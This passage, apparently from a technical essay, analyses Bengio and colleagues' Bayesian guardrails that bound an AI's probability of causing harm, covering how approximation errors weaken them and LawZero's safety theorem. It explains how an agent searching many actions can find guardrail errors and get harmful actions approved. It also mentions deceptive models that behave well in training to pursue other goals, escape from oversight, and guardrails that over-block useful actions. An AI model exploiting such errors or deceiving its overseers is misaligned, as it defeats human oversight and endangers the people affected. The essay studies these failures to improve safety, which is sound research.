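- The guardrail that averages over the posterior also prevented deaths at small C. At larger C it allowed many deaths and generally earned less reward than the guardrail that knew the truth.
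- With α close to 1, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail rarely rejected anything and deaths were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so both deaths and rewards were low. In between, it performed much like averaging.
- The Proposition 3.3 guardrail was about as cautious as the Proposition 4.5 guardrail with a low α. Its assumptions did not hold, because the agent's changing behaviour made the data dependent and different strings could define the same theory.

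A separate test measured how often the Proposition 4.5 bound was at least as high as the true harm probability. Since each string has a prior probability of 1/1,024, the proposition guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. For larger α, the bound still held far more often overall than the theory guaranteed, but this was because of less dangerous actions, where a mistake matters less. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually made the bound too low.

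In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio points out that these toy problems allow exact Bayesian calculations. The experiment therefore tests the decision rules without any error in the posterior. Repeating it with a trained sampler would be an easy way to measure the effect of approximation, because the correct answer is already known for all 1,024 strings.

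### Independent data need only the right ranking

Let Q be the approximation that a real system uses in place of the exact posterior P. The calculations with Q here and in the next two subsections are not in the paper, but they use the same algebra. With i.i.d. data, the theory that maximises Q × harm satisfies

harm(chosen theory) ≥ harm(truth) × Q(truth) / Q(chosen theory)

The bound therefore holds whenever Q gives the truth the highest probability. A probability of at least one half is enough, because no other theory can then have more. The exact posterior probability of the truth tends to one, and once it passes 0.9, the bound holds even if the total variation error stays at 0.4.

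In the earlier example of two theories that differ by 0.1 nats per observation, the exact posterior typically ranks the truth first after 69 observations. A variational approximation with a KL error of 10 nats is typically guaranteed to rank it first after about 283. For a network trained on simulated datasets, the error is measured as KL(P||Q), and an error below log 2 (0.69 nats) is enough to guarantee this ranking once the exact posterior has concentrated on the truth.

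If Q ranks a false theory first, the bound weakens by the ratio of that theory's probability to the truth's. For example, if Q gives the false theory a probability of 0.9 and the truth 0.1, the ratio is 9, and a true harm probability of 45% can appear as 5%. If Q omits the truth altogether, the inequality guarantees nothing.

An approximation can also make the guardrail too cautious. After 1,070 observations, a KL error of 10 nats can leave the false theory with a probability of 10.3%. If this theory predicts that an action is certain to cause harm, the guardrail's risk estimate will be 100% whenever the action's true harm probability is below about 11%. Under the exact posterior, this would happen only if the true probability were below about e^(−100).

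### Dependent data leave almost no room for error

With dependent data, the exact posterior can keep the truth at a very low probability forever. If Q gives the truth a probability of at least α at every time step, the truth is always a candidate and Proposition 4.5 holds with Q in place of P. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, with α = 0.0005, the truth is still a candidate at a probability of 0.0004 if it and the theories ranked above it together have at most 80% of the total probability.

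If the true theory has a prior probability of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, its probability under P is only guaranteed to be at least 0.0005. If Q can be wrong by 0.0005 about a single theory, it can assign the true theory a probability of zero, and no choice of α will correct that. If the error e is smaller, we can allow for it by setting α below 0.0005 − e.

This omission barely changes the usual measures of error. If Q drops a theory whose probability under P is 0.0005 and is otherwise exact, KL(Q||P) is 0.0005 nats, which is 20,000 times smaller than the 10 nats that variational inference can tolerate without losing consistency. Even KL(P||Q), which penalises omissions heavily, is only 0.003 nats if Q gives the true theory a probability of one in a million. In the three-theory table, dropping theory C causes an error of 0.01 nats and lowers the bound from 60% to 2%.

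Even a perfect sampler needs about 6,000 draws to have a 95% chance of finding a theory with a probability of 0.0005. To keep the chance of ever missing it below 1% over a million decisions, the sampler would need about 37,000 fresh draws for each decision. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the set of candidates is much harder than approximating the posterior.

Relative errors do much less damage. If Q understates the truth's probability by at most a factor of r, dividing α by r keeps the truth among the candidates. With r = 10, α falls from 0.0005 to 0.00005. This leads to more caution, because there can be about ten times as many candidates and each can block an action.

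Under the GFlowNet bound from Lei and colleagues, if the trajectory balance loss is at most 0.01 on every trajectory, no theory's probability is wrong by more than a factor of 1.22. An average loss of 0.01 does not guarantee this.

### A prior that halves with every bit

A designer has to choose α without knowing the truth's prior probability, which means deciding in advance how complex a truth to allow for. Under a prior that halves with each bit of description, the consequences for δ = 0.05 are:

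| Description of the truth | Prior probability | Upper limit on α | Upper limit on α if Q may be wrong by a factor of 1,000 | Exact draws to see a theory at the first limit, with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.001 | 5 × 10^(−5) | 5 × 10^(−8) | 61,000 |
| 20 bits | 10^(−6) | 5 × 10^(−8) | 5 × 10^(−11) | 63 million |
| 50 bits | 9 × 10^(−16) | 4 × 10^(−17) | 4 × 10^(−20) | 7 × 10^16 |
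| 300 bits | 5 × 10^(−91) | 2 × 10^(−92) | 2 × 10^(−95) | 10^92 |

If the truth takes 300 bits to describe, an additive error of 10^(−91) is too large, but a relative error by a factor of 1,000 has about the same effect on α as ten more bits. A system that needs this bound should therefore aim for accuracy in log probabilities, which the GFlowNet loss measures.

A low cut-off also keeps false theories among the candidates for a long time. Suppose the true theory takes 300 bits to describe, a rival takes ten, and the data favour the true theory by 0.1 nats per observation. The true theory typically becomes more probable than the rival after about 2,010 observations, but the rival remains a candidate until about 4,120. If the rival wrongly predicts that a useful action is harmful, the guardrail will block that action until then. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as their first open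 problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could reduce it.

### Estimating harm under each theory

Even when the true theory is among the candidates, the guardrail has to estimate the probability of harm under each one. Taking the maximum makes this easier because only the estimate for the true theory must not be far too low. If that estimate is at most 0.02 too low, the largest estimate plus 0.02 is still a valid bound, however wrong the others are. Overestimates for false theories only make the bound more conservative. With 1,000 candidates and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest overestimate is about 0.03 on average.

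The dangerous error is underestimating harm under the true theory, and this is likely when the harm is rare. If a system estimates harm by simulating a theory 1,000 times, and harm has a probability of 0.1% under that theory, 37% of the estimates will be exactly zero. A trained network can estimate harm without simulations, but underestimating a rare risk barely increases its training loss, as we saw earlier.

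The system also has to find the plausible theory that assigns the highest probability to harm before the agent can act. Bengio and colleagues propose sampling theories at a low temperature, which concentrates the samples on the highest-scoring ones. Another option is to train a GFlowNet with the reward prior × likelihood × harm for the proposed action. Suppose the true theory has a posterior probability of 0.0005 and assigns harm a probability of 0.9, while all other theories assign it 0.001. This sampler would draw the true theory 31% of the time, compared with once in 2,000 draws when sampling from the posterior. But it would need to learn the right distribution for every possible action, and training would still have to discover the true theory.

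Some theories agree about every observation and differ only about harm. Suppose harm means "harm has occurred" in one theory and "harm is recorded as having occurred" in another. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities doesn't change. Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability approaching one as α goes to zero, both remain candidates until the recording fails. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper. An approximate sampler may lose the first theory, and no observation before the tampering would favour restoring it.

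### Margins and extra computation

Bengio and colleagues list approximation error as their last open problem. They ask how to correct conservatively for a learned predictor's errors, given that neural networks lack robustness and are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They also ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

Researchers at LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, offer two partial answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes the first, a safety margin for "computational uncertainty", which comes from limited computation rather than limited data. If the network's probabilities are within 0.2 percentage points of the exact posterior's, a guardrail can keep the exact posterior's probability of harm below 1% by requiring the network's estimate to be below 0.8%.

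The second approach is to do more computation at run time. A component called the Explainer proposes unobserved facts relevant to the question, the network assigns them probabilities, and the system averages the answers over several sets of these facts.

A margin can account for missing modes only if the modeller knows how much of the posterior is missing. The paper assumes that the network converges to the exact posterior on the questions that arise in deployment, and leaves measuring computational uncertainty to future work. In the earlier example of a sampler that omits 40% of the posterior, the exact harm probability could be as high as 40.6% when the estimate is 1%. Comparing several networks would not reveal the omission if they all omit the same mode. No useful margin exists for a guardrail that uses the maximum over theories, because an omitted theory can give harm any probability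 up to one.

Averaging over more samples reduces random errors but not the errors the samples share, which arise because the same network assigns the probabilities in every sample. The Explainer could help if it happens to propose a fact from the missing mode and the network then rates that fact as plausible, but this isn't guaranteed.

### An agent that searches for errors

Proposition 4.5 holds for all actions and time steps simultaneously, so if the truth is among the candidates, an agent can compare a billion actions without finding one that violates the bound. Even rare errors in the harm estimates remove this protection.

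Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, independently for each action. An agent that submits 10,000 harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved, and an agent that submits 100,000 is almost certain to succeed. To keep that chance at 1% for 100,000 harmful actions, the error rate would have to be one in ten million. Limiting the number of actions an agent can submit helps, but an agent trained against the guardrail has already made many attempts during training.

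In the exploding bandit, the riskiest actions have the highest rewards, so an agent that always picks the approved action with the highest reward will tend to choose actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates, even if the agent intends no harm.

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues guarantee only that overconfident answers become rare on the questions asked in deployment, and acknowledge that some can remain after any finite amount of training. A search responds to the network's errors by changing which questions come up. A capable agent may look first for an error that occurs only once in a billion ordinary questions. The paper leaves adversarial questions outside its scope.

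### The argument that dangerous predictors are rare

The LawZero paper's main safety theorem limits the probability that training produces a network whose errors combine to cause serious harm, but it does not limit the error on each question.

The network answers questions with probabilities. A guardrail withholds an answer if the network estimates that releasing it would raise the log odds of a specified harm by at least a set amount. A network counts as dangerous if its answers, with the guardrail in place, would raise the log odds of that harm by more than a chosen limit compared with giving no answers. This increase is calculated under the exact posterior, so the theorem does not cover hazards that the exact posterior does not capture.

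Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning it never rewards or selects a network for the effects its answers have in the world. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. The network can still learn to predict the consequences of its answers.

The theorem groups all possible networks into bands with nearly equal training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band at random initialisation, and let C be the largest factor by which training raises that fraction within a band. Then, at every step of training,

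probability that the network is dangerous ≤ C × R

The proof is simple, because an average over the bands can't exceed the worst band. If R were 10^(−9) and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly, so the safety case depends on their reasons for expecting both to be small.

They expect R to be small because harms such as an escape from human oversight require many coordinated misjudgments. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot with 100 users and 100 critical turns per user. If 1% of the networks in a band misjudge any given turn and these errors are independent, the fraction that misjudge all 10,000 turns is 10^(−20,000). They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous networks.

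The chatbot figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a missing theory is a simple way for errors to be coordinated. A network that omits the theory that a certain style of conversation harms vulnerable users will underestimate the risk on all 10,000 turns for the same reason. If 1% of the networks in a band make this omission, and the omission is enough to cause the harm, R is at least 1%. Consequence-invariance does not prevent this, because no training signal has to favour the harm. The paper excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes from its scope, but that exclusion does not cover these mistakes, which would be honest but coordinated.

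An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. In its simplest case, a network's errors point in a random direction in a space with many independent dimensions, and the network is dangerous if too large a share of its squared error falls in the dimensions that matter for harm. With a million dimensions, of which 1% matter, the probability that this share exceeds 2% is below 10^(−849). With 100 dimensions, the same formula shows only that the probability is at most 82%. The argument therefore depends on how many independent ways real networks can be wrong, and a missing theory reduces that number by making many errors vary together. Bengio and colleagues note that their estimate can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions that barely affect the loss.

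For readers who doubt that C is small, the paper offers a fallback argument that applies in the limit of unlimited compute. A network that has converged to the exact posterior is as safe as the exact posterior behind the same guardrail. The exact posterior must still be safe over the whole deployment. For example, if 1,000 answers each raised the log odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects added up, odds of one in a million would rise to about 2%.

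They also propose testing the claim that R is small by searching for dangerous networks among those with nearly the same loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

### Do trained networks inherit Bayesian error bounds?

Alignment researchers disagree about how much Bayesian theory carries over to networks trained by gradient descent. One such dispute is about a system that keeps many theories, tracks their posterior probabilities and acts only when the plausible ones agree.

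The sceptics expect developers to prefer an efficient local search to anything like full Bayesian inference, however much computing power they have. Gradient descent may be loosely Bayesian, but they think it behaves more like a search for the single most probable theory, and a consensus rule also needs the other probable theories. They doubt that retraining from new starting points would supply these, because networks trained in the same way tend to behave alike. They also find it little reassurance that the true theory is in the space if the search first finds a deceptive model, one that behaves well during training in order to pursue another goal later.

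The defenders reply that there is no sharp line between gradient descent and Bayesian inference. They expect any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian inference, meaning that it needs little data to learn any theory with reasonable probability under a rich prior. If gradient descent finds only the most probable theory, random starting points or a noisier search might find the others. They also suggest training a network on simulated worlds drawn from the prior, with a reward that favours abstaining over a confident mistake. If the real world is also a draw from that prior, the network can't distinguish deployment from training, so a low failure rate in training carries over. The sceptics object that a competitive system needs real-world data, which would let it distinguish the two.

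The deep ensemble in the earlier comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo recovered some of the posterior's uncertainty, but its total variation error averaged 0.12. The dependent-data bound can fail with an error of only 0.0005.

On the second point, we can calculate how strong the defenders' argument is. If a network makes no dangerous mistake in a million simulated worlds, then with 95% confidence its failure rate is at most about three in a million on average over the prior. As with networks trained on simulated datasets, the rate under the true theory can be higher. If the true theory has a prior probability of 0.01, the rate could be three in 10,000, and for a 300-bit theory the test sets no useful limit. The sceptics agree that the difficulty lies in the assumption about the prior, and they doubt that it holds in practice.
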